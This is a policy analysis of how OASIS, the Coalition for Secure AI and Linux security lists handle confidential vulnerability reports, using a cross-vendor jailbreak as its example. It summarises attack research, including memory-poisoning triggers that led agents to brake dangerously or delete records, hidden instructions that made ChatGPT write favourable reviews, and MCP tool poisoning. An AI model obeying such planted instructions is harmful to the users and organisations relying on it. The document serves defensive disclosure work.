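OASIS does have a procedure for working in secret. It grew out of a case in late 2018, when a researcher contacted the technical committee for MQTT, a messaging standard for connected devices, to report a possible vulnerability in the standard. OASIS had no procedure for this, so staff had to improvise a way for a group to work in private, which Chet Ensign, OASIS's chief technical community steward, described in an April 2020 email as "anathema to our guiding principles". OASIS's technical advisers then looked at other standards bodies and found that they also generally lacked the basics for receiving reports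 and fixing flaws. Ensign thought open projects would need a policy even more than the standards committees did.

The current version of the *Vulnerability Handling & Disclosure Policy*, which OASIS (2023) approved in June of that year, states openly that its procedures may temporarily suspend the requirements for transparency and public records. A report under it goes through these steps:

1. Whoever receives the report acknowledges it within 72 hours, tells the people responsible for the affected work and keeps the details off any public channel. In an open project, the people responsible are the governing board.
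2. The board can discuss the report in a closed "executive session". Someone takes minutes, which must note that the session was closed, but the board need not publish them.
3. If the board agrees that the flaw exists, it appoints a response team. Unless the problem is minor and quick to solve, OASIS gives the team a private workspace and private copies of any code it needs. Outside experts can join the team if they accept a free temporary membership and sign the membership agreement.
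4. The board decides when to warn organisations whose products the flaw affects, and can set an embargo so that they have time to install a fix.
5. OASIS staff publish information about the flaw after 90 days at most, unless OASIS's executive director, its board of directors or a legal authority tells them not to. The executive director or the board can also order earlier publication if secrecy puts users or OASIS's reputation at too much risk.

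The OASIS policy sets no limit on how long the executive director or the board can hold back publication, whereas the Eclipse Foundation's policy requires every vulnerability to become public eventually. In principle, then, OASIS already has a way to keep information secret indefinitely.

However, the policy covers only flaws in OASIS's own work. OASIS told members in October 2023 that open standards are not typically sources of software vulnerabilities, but that it should follow best practice and offer a channel for flaws in "our work". In the process document that accompanies the policy, OASIS (2023) limits the scope to its websites, standards, repositories and projects. Commercial products are out of scope even if they are built on an OASIS standard, and the finder should report flaws in them to their makers. The five vendors' models are commercial products that the project didn't make,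 so the engineer in the example would have to contact each vendor separately.

The result would be different if the project had published a filter for blocking jailbreaks and the prompt got past it. The filter would then be an OASIS work product with a vulnerability, and the governing board could study the prompt in a private workspace. All five vendors in this example have seats on that board, so their representatives could learn of the attack in confidence. The team's task would still be to repair the filter, and the policy gives it no authority over the vendors' models. After 90 days, staff would normally publish information about the flaw, but the policy doesn't specify whether that must include the working prompt.

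Some of the terms would also worry a company with something dangerous to report. Anyone who submits a report grants OASIS and all its members a perpetual licence to copy, transmit and distribute it. The policy's instructions to keep details private while a team works on them still apply, but the licence gives a large group of organisations rights over the text. The response team must take "reasonable care" to keep its messages to affected organisations private, but OASIS declines to guarantee privacy and tells team members to expect that their records could become public. Under the sponsors' membership agreement, OASIS's total liability to a member can't exceed the member's annual dues. These terms are sensible for a bug in a messaging standard, but they offer little security to a company reporting a prompt that extracts weapons instructions.

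OASIS encourages people who find a vulnerability in a project to use the project's own reporting process first, if it has one. A project could therefore write a better intake procedure for flaws in its own tools. That procedure would not make the project a clearing house for flaws in its sponsors' products, because clause 9.1 would still govern its other technical discussions.

The OASIS board could change the host rules that stand in the way, but members can't do so by agreeing among themselves. The board has already suspended transparency for one kind of work, and any change it makes to the *Open Project Rules* applies to existing projects as soon as it takes effect. The sponsors of a coalition also chose the open-project form. According to its *Policies & Guidelines*, OASIS has separate operating rules for a service that helps groups form and run their own foundations. A coalition that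 wanted a confidential branch might have more freedom using that service, though it would lose some of the simplicity of joining an existing programme.

### Public formats for private exchange

OASIS technical committees have also contributed to confidential exchange by developing, in public, three formats that organisations use to share security information, often under tight restrictions. For example, only members of the committee for the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) can post to its discussion list, but anyone can read the archive. The formats are public too, though senders can restrict the messages they write in them as tightly as they like.

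**STIX** (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a machine-readable language for describing threats. Users describe an attacker, a technique, a piece of malware or a suspicious internet address as separate objects, and record how they are related. They can attach a Traffic Light Protocol label to a whole object or to part of it. For example, they might label the description of a technique GREEN and the victim's name RED in the same report. The recipient's software can read the labels and withhold the restricted parts when it passes on the rest.

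**TAXII** (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending such descriptions between computers. An organisation runs a server that holds one or more collections of threat data. Other organisations log in, and the operator decides which collections each may read or add to. One server can hold both a public collection and one that only six companies can open.

**CSAF** is a format for security advisories, in which vendors tell customers which products have a flaw and what to do about it. Each advisory lists the affected products, the status of each version and the available remedies, so a customer's software can check it against an inventory of what the customer runs. The format also has a field for a Traffic Light Protocol label. Under version 2.0 of the standard, anyone may download advisories with the public label, and providers must put AMBER and RED advisories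 behind access controls.

ICASI, an industry consortium, developed CSAF's forerunner, the Common Vulnerability Reporting Framework. Before the framework existed, vendors documented vulnerabilities in ad hoc and sometimes chaotic ways. ICASI handed it to OASIS in 2016. According to Global Security Mag's *ICASI Transfers Development of Security Open Standard to OASIS*, the transfer was meant to encourage broader participation. CSAF 2.0 became an OASIS standard in November 2022 and has since become an international standard. Justin Murphy, who works on vulnerability disclosure at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has co-chaired the CSAF committee.

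Openness helps this kind of work because a format is useful only if many organisations adopt it, and they are more likely to do so if they can read, test and build on it without paying or signing a confidentiality agreement. Knowing the format, such as which field of an advisory holds the product's name, is of almost no use to attackers.

With these tools, the company that found the jailbreak could do much better than post it to a repository. It could write a CSAF advisory that names the five affected models, label it AMBER and put it on a server that only the five security teams can access. If it had also seen criminals using the prompt, it could describe the technique and the accounts involved in STIX and share them through a restricted TAXII collection. Each vendor's systems could retrieve the data automatically and search for similar activity. After the vendors fixed their models, the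 company could publish a version of the advisory without the prompt. None of these messages would pass through an OASIS project, so clause 9.1 wouldn't apply.

The people who use these formats still have to make the hardest decisions. Someone must decide which companies get an account on a TAXII server, and the participants need a binding agreement to respect the labels. If the five companies have no such agreement when the jailbreak appears, a well-structured advisory won't oblige them to respect its labels.

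Advisories also suit ordinary software better than AI models. A CSAF advisory is built around product versions, listing which are affected and which are fixed. A company can change a hosted model's behaviour without announcing a new version, and a fix may block only some wordings of a jailbreak. An advisory for a jailbreak would ideally record how often the prompt succeeded, which safeguards were on and what kind of harmful answer it produced. An open project could work out those fields in public, using an invented, harmless prompt as its test case.

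## The Coalition for Secure AI: what it took on and what it left out

CoSAI has worked under OASIS's visibility rules since it launched at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. Adkins and Venables (2024), both security executives at Google, announced it for the company in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* and wrote that pulling the coalition together had taken the past year.

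The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) lists fourteen founding sponsors. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal were Premier Sponsors, the top tier, and the others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. A year later, CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations, according to its *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025).

Meta joined as a Premier Sponsor in February 2026. CoSAI's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) reports more than 40 partners and names the other Premier Sponsors as EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Intel had left the top tier by then, and so had Palo Alto Networks, which was a Premier Sponsor in 2025. Half of the ten Premier Sponsors (three security vendors, an accounting firm and a payments company) presumably care mainly about securing AI that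 other companies developed.

Each sponsor has a vote on the governing board, which approves official publications. A technical steering committee oversees the technical work. According to CoSAI (2026), OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance joined the committee in the coalition's second year.

The work began in three workstreams, and CoSAI later added a fourth. CoSAI gives each one a public repository on GitHub:

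- Software supply chain security, which includes recording who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since
- Preparing defenders for the effects of AI on cybersecurity
- AI security risk governance, which covers checklists, scorecards and lists of risks and controls
- Secure design of agentic systems, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves (the later addition)

### The scope clause

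CoSAI's *OP Charter* calls the project's scope "broad by design". The project covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, to reduce "security risks specific to AI systems". The charter's examples include model theft, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), prompt injection (slipping malicious instructions into text that a model reads) and "scaled abuse prevention". It also lists several attacks on privacy, including membership inference (working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing private information from the model's behaviour).

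The charter then excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content and "other topics in the domain of content safety".

Almost all of these topics are safe to discuss in general terms, so the table ranks them by the most dangerous detail a member might plausibly bring to a meeting. The ratings are rough judgements, and CoSAI does not publish its own.

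| Topic | In scope? | Most dangerous plausible detail | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Yes | An open route to a leading developer's weights | Very high, because nobody can recall stolen weights and thieves can strip out the safeguards |
| Data poisoning | Yes | The phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour in a model people already use | High until the developer repairs or replaces the model |
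| Prompt injection | Yes | A working attack on an assistant that can read email or make payments | High while the product remains vulnerable |
| Attacks on privacy | Yes | A method that recovers personal records from a live model | Moderate to high, because nobody can make leaked records private again |
| Scaled abuse prevention | Yes | The signals a company uses to spot abusive accounts | Moderate, because attackers can adapt but the company can change the signals |
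| Malware generation | No | A method for getting working malware out of a model | High, and possibly lasting |
| Phishing content | No | Prompts that produce convincing fraudulent messages | Low to moderate |
| Misinformation and hateful content | No | Prompts that get past a model's filters | Usually low to moderate |
| Bias and hallucinations | No | Rarely any | Low |

CoSAI's charter defines its scope by subject rather than by hazard. It covers attacks on AI systems but not harmful outputs from them. The most dangerous entry is therefore in scope, along with plenty of other hazardous information, while bias and hallucinations, which anyone could discuss on a public mailing list, are out.

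"Scaled abuse prevention" fits the division badly. The charter doesn't define the term and lists it among risks, although it is a defence. It presumably means stopping people who misuse an AI service in bulk, for instance through thousands of automated accounts. If those accounts write phishing emails, a company trying to stop the abuse would need to study both the accounts, which are in scope, and the emails, which are not.

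The charter also covers cyberattacks only in part. It excludes malware generation, but the second workstream's tasks include helping defenders prepare for "the offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models". A group could advise companies to install patches faster without knowing how well the models can attack. It would need that information to say how much faster, and developers often restrict test results of this kind.

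The coalition's early plans went further. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* mentions recommendations for preventing the abuse of public language models, guidance on building AI red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) and "responsible scaling policies". AI developers use that last term for commitments to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Such a policy would be hard to write without discussing dangerous capabilities.

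Later papers include a stricter statement of CoSAI's focus. It calls other aspects of trustworthy AI important but out of scope, and adds "safety", ethics, fairness, explainability, consumer privacy and deepfakes to the exclusions. Neither this statement nor the charter's scope clause mentions biological or chemical weapons, but "safety" presumably covers them.

### What CoSAI has published

CoSAI lists six publications from its second year. They cover signing machine-learning files, incident response, the Model Context Protocol, the future of agentic security, agents' identities and access rights, and how responsibility for security should be shared. None is mainly about the offensive capabilities of AI models. CoSAI also maintains tools, two of which began as donations from sponsors.

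CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a 66-page guide for security teams. It covers what to log, whom to involve, how to contain an attack and how to restore a system. It includes six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures written in CACAO, an OASIS format. In the playbook for poisoned training data, a team scans the dataset for anomalies, compares the results with known poisoning patterns, and has a person confirm the finding. The playbook doesn't include the patterns. A company would add its own, and could keep the finished playbook private.

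The framework's five case studies all come from material that was already public. Four summarise research papers. In one, researchers planted malicious examples in the memory of AI agents, so that a short trigger in a later request caused the agent to retrieve and follow them. The attack succeeded from start to finish at least 63 per cent of the time across three agents, and could make a driving agent brake dangerously or a hospital agent delete patient records. The case study gives success rates and describes how the triggers work, but doesn't include the text of any trigger.

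Another case study comes closer to explaining how to carry out an attack. Researchers hid instructions in documents and web pages to make ChatGPT write favourable peer reviews and recommend invented products. CoSAI describes where they put the instructions and summarises the wording. An attacker could learn something from this, but more from the original paper, which the framework links to.

The fifth case, the 2019 breach at Capital One, is the only real breach among the framework's cases, and it did not involve an AI model. A former Amazon cloud employee exploited a misconfigured firewall to obtain temporary credentials, then copied data on more than 106 million people. Capital One had logs of the intrusion but learned of it only when an outsider reported it responsibly. CoSAI doesn't collect this kind of report from its members.

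CoSAI does not apply its exclusions strictly. Its framework lists jailbreaks, malware generation and phishing content as incident types, though the closing pages rule the last two out of scope. It covers them very briefly, and malware gets only a one-line definition and a one-line example. The framework's example of a "rogue" AI agent is one that closes a curtain when its user says thanks.

The framework also advises on sharing information about attacks, which CoSAI describes as one of defenders' greatest advantages. It points readers to industry sharing centres, government agencies, the public AI Incident Database and FIRST, and recommends reporting AI vulnerabilities to the companies that provide the models. It doesn't name CoSAI as a place to send any of this. That omission is some of the clearest evidence that the coalition doesn't see collecting such reports as its role, since the framework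 would have been the natural place to advertise a channel for them.

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) covers threats to MCP, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI models to outside tools and data. It sorts 34 threats into twelve categories. Seven of the threats are specific to the protocol, eight are known threats that change or get worse when a model is involved, and 19 are ordinary security problems. One of the seven is "tool poisoning", in which an attacker changes a tool's description so that an AI agent wrongly trusts or misuses the tool.

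The paper opens with three incidents and links to a public account of each. A flaw in Asana's AI features exposed data across organisations and may have affected up to 1,000. A bug in a WordPress plugin affected more than 100,000 sites before its maker patched it in June 2025. Researchers showed that instructions hidden in a support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to reveal private database tables.

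The paper does describe weaknesses that nobody has fully fixed: language models can't reliably tell instructions from data, the protocol lacks built-in support for fine-grained permissions, and its servers often accept connections from the whole network when they should accept them only from the same machine. Describing classes of weakness is much less dangerous than publishing a working attack on a named product. It still creates a small attention hazard, but the benefit of publication clearly outweighs it, because thousands of developers set up these servers themselves and the paper can't help them without telling them what to check.

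**The Risk Map** is more general still. Google donated it to CoSAI, as OASIS Open announced in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI publishes it as a set of files that list the components of an AI system, the risks to each, the controls that reduce those risks, and whether the model's creator or its user is involved. A typical entry is a category such as data poisoning, with references to other public frameworks. A company could use the map to check for risks it has missed, but the map would be of very little use to someone planning an attack.

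Project CodeGuard is a set of rules meant to stop AI systems that write software from making common mistakes, such as leaving passwords in code, using weak encryption or failing to check user input. Security textbooks have covered these mistakes for decades, and each developer who adopts the rules makes new software a little safer. According to OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026), the rules work with several coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

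None of these four works appears to contain a secret unpatched flaw in a particular product, live data about an attacker, or a test of a model's most dangerous capabilities. The charter keeps the coalition's work separate from its members' internal projects and lets each company choose what to contribute. Google and Cisco each donated something they had already developed. If either company also had sensitive findings from the same work, it could have withheld them without telling CoSAI that they existed.

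The papers also include rules for contributors who use AI to help draft them. The rules require human review for accuracy, relevance and quality, and make contributors responsible for copyright. The rules don't include a check for information that could help an attacker. CoSAI would need one if it took on more detailed work, though it may seem unnecessary for guidance this general.

### Security reports and minutes

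CoSAI's main GitHub page doesn't give an address for security reports. The steering committee's page directs questions and comments to GitHub issues or the committee's email list. Both are public under the host's rules, which makes them bad places to report a vulnerability. Someone who found a flaw in CodeGuard could use OASIS's confidential procedure, but that procedure doesn't cover flaws in a sponsor's model.

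None of the interest groups within the workstreams seems to be responsible for exchanging information about vulnerabilities or incidents either. One group works on telemetry, the records a system keeps of its own activity. CoSAI's published work on telemetry advises companies on what to record, and they can follow that advice without sending CoSAI their records.

The steering committee keeps its minutes in a public repository, along with its policies for contributors and maintainers. OASIS requires the minutes to record only outcomes, and sponsors can also talk privately, so the minutes are weak evidence about how much sensitive information the members exchange. But they make it harder for the committee to run a confidential programme without contributors noticing.

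### Why the scope is so narrow

CoSAI may have made these choices because its host forbids more, because its founders wanted to work on security and leave safety to others, or because its largest sponsors already had the Frontier Model Forum for sensitive matters.

The host's rules prevent CoSAI from running an official confidential exchange about flaws in its members' products, but they govern where a project works and don't restrict its subjects. CoSAI could publish a guide to stopping models from writing malware, or a test for bias, without breaking those rules. The founders probably didn't write the scope clause to keep hazardous information out of a public archive, since the clause excludes bias and includes model theft.

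The rules might still explain why CoSAI treats dangerous topics so generally. A contributor who knows that the archive is permanent has good reason to describe a class of attack without including a working example. But the intended readership could explain it equally well. The charter promises free resources for developers "regardless of their experience or budget", and most of those developers need to know which defences to install. CoSAI might have written much the same papers even if its host had offered private workspaces.

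The founders also chose OASIS as their host, and if they already intended to publish everything, they gave up nothing by accepting its rules. There is no public account of them asking for a confidential branch and being refused, which would be the best evidence that the rules constrained them.

The second explanation has the most direct support. The charter names security as the goal and puts most of its exclusions under the heading of content safety. Adkins and Venables presented CoSAI as a way to develop common security standards, building on a framework that Google had released the year before. Cisco's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* describes it as complementing existing initiatives by focusing on how organisations can use AI securely. The MCP paper excludes general questions of model safety and alignment "beyond their security implications". The sponsors also fit this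 explanation, since a payments company urgently needs to protect its AI systems from attack but has much less reason to study whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

Specialists have not yet settled the line between security and safety. CoSAI is a founding participant in MOSAIC, a group of AI security standards bodies that formed in April 2026. According to GlobeNewswire (2026), MOSAIC planned to agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk" as one of its first steps.

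This explanation accounts well for the list of topics, but not for the lack of hazardous information within them. Security organisations routinely handle secrets. The CERT Coordination Center, for example, spent weeks privately warning AI companies about two jailbreaks before it published them. A coalition devoted purely to security could have done the same for prompt injection, which is within CoSAI's scope. So the founders must also have decided, or assumed, that CoSAI would write guidance and leave others to handle live flaws.

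The Frontier Model Forum may help to explain that second decision. Five of CoSAI's founding sponsors (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) also belong to this closed forum. The launch announcement lists it first among CoSAI's planned collaborators, and the charter says that CoSAI should work with it and others "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts".

There is no further evidence that the coalition left sensitive matters to the Forum. The charter lists the Forum last of five organisations, after the Open Source Security Foundation, the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Partnership on AI. It doesn't give the Forum any special role or say that sensitive matters belong there. Two bodies that both published guidance would have the same reason to avoid duplicating each other's work.

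The Forum also couldn't have served most of the sponsors. It is for developers of the most advanced models, which presumably rules out PayPal, EY and Zscaler. The five companies in both bodies had only five of the fourteen founding sponsors' votes on CoSAI's board, though they may have had more influence when the founders were drafting the charter. A private branch of CoSAI might well have seemed redundant to those five, but it would have been more useful to a security vendor that discovered a prompt injection affecting all five companies' products.

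## Private security lists in the Linux community

CoSAI avoids handling live flaws in its sponsors' products, but Linux developers have privately shared details of unpatched flaws for well over a decade. Linux is an open-source operating system. Its core, the kernel, controls the hardware and stops one user's programs from interfering with another's. Volunteers and company employees write the kernel in public, and organisations such as Red Hat and Debian combine it with other software into complete systems called distributions. Both the developers who can write a fix and the organisations that can deliver it to users should therefore learn of a serious kernel flaw before attackers do.

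### Three private channels

Linux kernel developers and Linux distributions each have a private channel for security flaws, and the kernel developers run another for flaws in processors and other hardware. The rules for all three channels are public. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* covers the kernel's security contact, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* covers the linux-distros list, and the Linux kernel's *Embargoed hardware issues* covers the hardware channel.

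| | Kernel security contact | linux-distros | Embargoed hardware process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | A few security officers, the maintainers of the affected code, and anyone they need to develop a fix | Named security staff of distributions that meet published criteria | Developers chosen for each flaw, and staff of the affected companies |
| What binds them | A written rule of confidentiality, but no signed agreement | The list's policy, which every member must accept | A memorandum of understanding; anyone who breaks it is out |
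| Longest embargo | 7 days once a fix is ready, exceptionally 14 | 14 days from the first message | No fixed limit; the parties negotiate a date |
| What must become public | The fix | Enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw too | The fixes, to everyone at once |

The Linux kernel's private security contact is meant only for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. Most of the reports it receives turn out to be ordinary bugs that belonged on a public list. According to the kernel documentation, a small closed group tends to write worse fixes because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely.

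The time limit starts only when a fix is ready, so the developers can take as long as they need to write one. After that, the only valid reason for delay is to give companies time for testing and large rollouts. The team then keeps everything except the fix confidential "in perpetuity" unless the person who reported the flaw agrees to release it. That includes the original report, the discussion, any working attack code and the reporter's identity. The team has no equivalent of Eclipse's rule of eventual publication. But a kernel fix is a change to public code, and a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from it.

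**The linux-distros list** belongs to Openwall, a computer security project. To join, a distribution needs at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming known. It also needs someone to vouch for it, either a current list member or a long-standing, unaffiliated participant in oss-security, Openwall's public list. Applicants make their case on oss-security, so anyone can follow the admissions process, though very few people can read linux-distros itself.

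Members may tell only colleagues who have to work on the fix. They can't tell their customers or the rest of their company, or quietly ship the fix early. A member who leaks something must tell the list at once, investigate, and report how far the information spread. Openwall treats its rules as a stricter form of TLP:AMBER, but members must read the risks in the label's definition as risks to the users of their distributions, not to their own organisations. An AI coalition could adapt the label in the same way to cover the people a jailbreak might endanger.

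The 14-day limit applies whether or not a fix exists, and Openwall prefers embargoes of under seven days. The limit has barely changed in years. Openwall (2012) allowed up to 19 days, but only for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that disclosure could wait until the following Monday or Tuesday. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must describe it on oss-security. They may hold back working attack code, but Openwall encourages them to post it within 1 to 30 days. Openwall also warns that after disclosure it may publish any message sent to the list, so the list is unsuitable for information that stays dangerous.

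Because the two time limits start at different points, kernel developers ask people not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Otherwise the 14 days could run out while the flaw is still unfixed.

**The hardware process** came after Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that became public in 2018 and affected most operating systems. Two weeks is rarely enough to fix such a flaw, because chip makers and rival software companies have to cooperate, and the chip's own software often has to change too. Solar Designer (2023), the founder of linux-distros, acknowledged this in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* and was glad that almost nobody had brought processor flaws to the list.

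The hardware team's three officers are Linux creator Linus Torvalds, Greg Kroah-Hartman and Thomas Gleixner. They set up a separate encrypted mailing list for each flaw and choose the developers who will work on it. If the developers need to bring in another expert, the company that reported the flaw has five working days to object. The developers write the fix in a private repository and may not use shared machines, such as an employer's system for testing code.

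The team isn't a formal body, so it can't sign non-disclosure agreements and offers a memorandum of understanding instead. Anyone who breaks it loses access to information about the current flaw and all future ones. The Linux kernel documentation calls this "a highly effective deterrent" but gives no record of violations. The claim is plausible, since kernel developers depend on each other's trust and their employers want them involved when the next processor flaw appears.

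This process shows that an open host can support confidential work on other companies' products. It handles flaws in commercial processors, whereas the exceptions at Eclipse and OASIS cover only flaws in the host's own work. The Linux Foundation runs the servers for the encrypted lists. Its technical staff could read the messages, but their employment contracts require them to keep the contents confidential. AMD, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and others have appointed "ambassadors" who explain the process to colleagues.

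Five AI companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak could copy much of this process, including a separate list for each flaw, named experts, a negotiated disclosure date and the exclusion of anyone who leaks information. However, kernel developers repair one shared body of code, while each AI company would have to repair its own model and might not want rivals to see how.

### A four-hour embargo

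In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found two kernel flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine on all major distributions. He called the pair Dirty Frag, and one of the attacks that circulated was called Copy Fail 2. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) and the list's own log give most of the sequence:

- On 29 and 30 April Kim reported the flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers and sent patches to the mailing list for networking code.
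- On 5 May a fix for one of the flaws went into a public repository.
- On 7 May, at 15:01 UTC, he sent the details and a working attack to linux-distros and proposed a five-day embargo.
- Later that day an unrelated third party published details and an attack for one of the flaws. Kim obtained the distributions' agreement and published everything at 18:59.

The embargo had lasted four hours, and one of the two flaws still had no patch.

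The same evening, SiCk (2026), a programmer who had published one of the attacks, wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that it was "not a break from inside the embargo", although it had looked as though someone on the list had leaked information. SiCk had built the attack from the public fix, which the security developer Brad Spengler had already discussed openly. This account shows that an attack could be built without a leak, but it covers only one of the attacks in circulation, so it doesn't rule out a leak.

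Under Openwall's policy, a flaw normally counts as public once its fix is in a public repository. Openwall has made exceptions for recent kernel flaws where the fix doesn't look like a security fix. The code is then public, but the fact that it fixes a security flaw is kept secret. This secrecy worked as long as few people had the time and skill to study every kernel change, but a language model can read them all.

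The public fix also accidentally opened another route for attackers, which stayed open for about nine days, according to a message from Kim reproduced in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026). Reviewers missed the problem even though the patch had been on a public mailing list, while kernel developers argue that public review leads to better fixes.

Most embargoes end less dramatically. Openwall (2026) recorded 139 reports to its private lists by October, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The lists received 69 reports in the first half of the year, up from 40 in the same period of 2025, when the median embargo was about the same (Openwall, 2025). Two kernel flaws after Dirty Frag, ITScape in June and Januscape in July, also had planned embargoes of five days, and both embargoes lasted about that long. Another kernel flaw in May became public after less than four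 hours, five days ahead of schedule.

Some embargoes ran well past the 14-day limit. One kernel flaw that was due for disclosure on 31 March did not appear on oss-security until 7 May. In other cases the flaw had become public elsewhere and only the posting to oss-security was late, so the delay was less serious than it looks. The longest delay, nearly 58 days, was for a report that eventually appeared on oss-security under the heading "AI slop". Its sender had asked for 90 days of secrecy.

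These figures measure when flaws became public, so they can't show how often an attacker found the same flaw during the embargo and kept it secret.

### Treating AI-found flaws as public

On 6 May, the day before Dirty Frag became public, Torvalds proposed that the kernel's security team treat any flaw found by AI as public. He argued that if someone finds a flaw with more or less standard AI tools, other people can find it the same way, so it is not a secret. In his view, the only reason to use a private list is that a flaw isn't publicly known. Otherwise, secrecy just makes the flaw harder to fix.

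Torvalds was responding to a draft by Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, who was rewriting the instructions for reporting security flaws. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) called the claim "only 99.9% true". He had used AI tools to find flaws himself and knew that the results depend partly on luck and on how a person guides the tool. He wanted to allow for a finder who had done something unusual. But he also reported that the number of duplicates had risen sharply, with up to three reports of the same flaw arriving within two days.

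Kroah-Hartman sided with Torvalds, citing the duplicates. He also argued that the output of AI models is public anyway because AI companies train on it, or at least outsiders monitor it. The duplicates are much better evidence than this second claim, which he did not support and which would depend on the company and the terms of the account.

Joshua Peisach, another participant in the discussion, objected that a flaw anyone could find is different from one that people have found. Announcing a flaw draws wide attention to something that perhaps only a handful of people knew about. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. Peisach also suggested that the rule could be temporary, since any body of code has a finite number of bugs.

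Tarreau replied that the team had seen about one duplicate a day in the previous week. He had also asked a language model on his own computer to look for one class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code. Without a hint, it had found a recently published flaw. In his view, if one language model can find a flaw, others can too, and criminals may have been using it for weeks or months. He thought it was more important to stop people publishing working attacks, because unskilled attackers do the most damage and can't write their own.

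The final rule reflects that last point. Under the Linux kernel instructions, anyone who finds a bug using AI must treat it as public but must not publish the reproducer, which is the code or steps that trigger the bug. They should only say that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. Kroah-Hartman approved the wording (greg k-h, 2026). Tarreau posted the revised instructions on 9 May, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted them on 12 May. In the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*, Corbet explained the hurry by saying that some of the people reporting bugs might actually read the instructions.

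Kernel developers changed a basic rule about secrecy in six days, through an ordinary patch. To make a similar change, a coalition under OASIS would have to persuade the OASIS board.

The rule covers any AI assistance, so it is broader than Torvalds's argument, which excluded special hardware and efforts on the scale of a nation state. If an AI company found a kernel flaw with a powerful model that only it could use, few others could repeat the discovery, at least until a rival had a similar model. The company would still have to treat the flaw as public. The same document advises people who are unsure whether a bug is a security flaw to report it privately, so a cautious finder could reasonably hesitate to treat the flaw as public.

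### The odds of rediscovery

How long a flaw is worth keeping secret depends on how quickly other people are likely to find it. Suppose they find it at a constant average rate of *r* times per day. The chance that nobody finds it in *T* days is then exp(−*rT*), so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − exp(−*rT*). The rates below are hypothetical.

| Rate of discovery by others | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
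|---|---|---|---|---|
| One find a year | 2% | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| One find a month (30 days) | 21% | 37% | 63% | 95% |
| One find every ten days | 50% | 75% | 95% | Over 99% |

A 90-day embargo is reasonable if other people find the same flaw once a year on average. If they find it every ten days, someone else will usually find it within even the 14 days that linux-distros allows.

Estimates from before language models were close to the top row or below it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of attacks on unknown flaws, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year. The same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate discoveries in public bug records and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. At a constant rate, these estimates imply between 1 and 5 per cent over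 a 90-day embargo.

The duplicate reports Tarreau described suggest a much higher rate for some kernel flaws in 2026. His figures don't give an average because he reported the worst cases and a daily total, but not the number of different flaws the team had received. The duplicates also came from people who reported what they found, so they provide little evidence about attackers.

The rate is unlikely to be constant either. When a better model comes out, many people may run it on the same code in the same week, so discoveries will bunch together. Some flaws are also much easier to find than others. Corbet questioned whether confidentiality still made sense for Akrites, a shared response team founded in 2026. A developer using the name bluca replied that once the easy flaws had been found, access to a leading model would not be enough. Someone who knew the project well would have to write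 very good prompts and guide the model carefully, or the result would at best be minor improvements with no real effect on security. Another developer, who had sorted through many AI reports, agreed that very few were useful.

If bluca is right, flaws that are easy to find belong near the bottom of the table and those that are hard to find belong near the top. A single rule for everything found with AI will then be too open for the hard-to-find flaws, which may also be the most valuable to a skilled attacker. But better models keep making such flaws easier to find, so one that took an expert a month may take a beginner an afternoon six months later.

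Even a high rate of rediscovery doesn't prove that immediate publication is better, because publication certainly gives attackers the flaw, while they only might find it during an embargo. If others find the flaw at rate *r* and everyone who finds it attacks at once, the expected time that attackers can use it during an embargo of *T* days is *T* − (1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r*. With one find every ten days and a 14-day embargo, that is about six and a half days. Immediate publication would do better only if it produced a fix sooner than that. If just one finder in ten is an attacker, the figure drops to less than a day, and very few projects can write, test and release a fix that fast.

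This calculation leaves out two points in favour of the kernel's rule. Attackers need time to turn a description into a working attack, especially if the reproducer stays private. Public discussion also spares a small security team from handling every report itself, which matters when the team is overwhelmed with reports, as Tarreau described.

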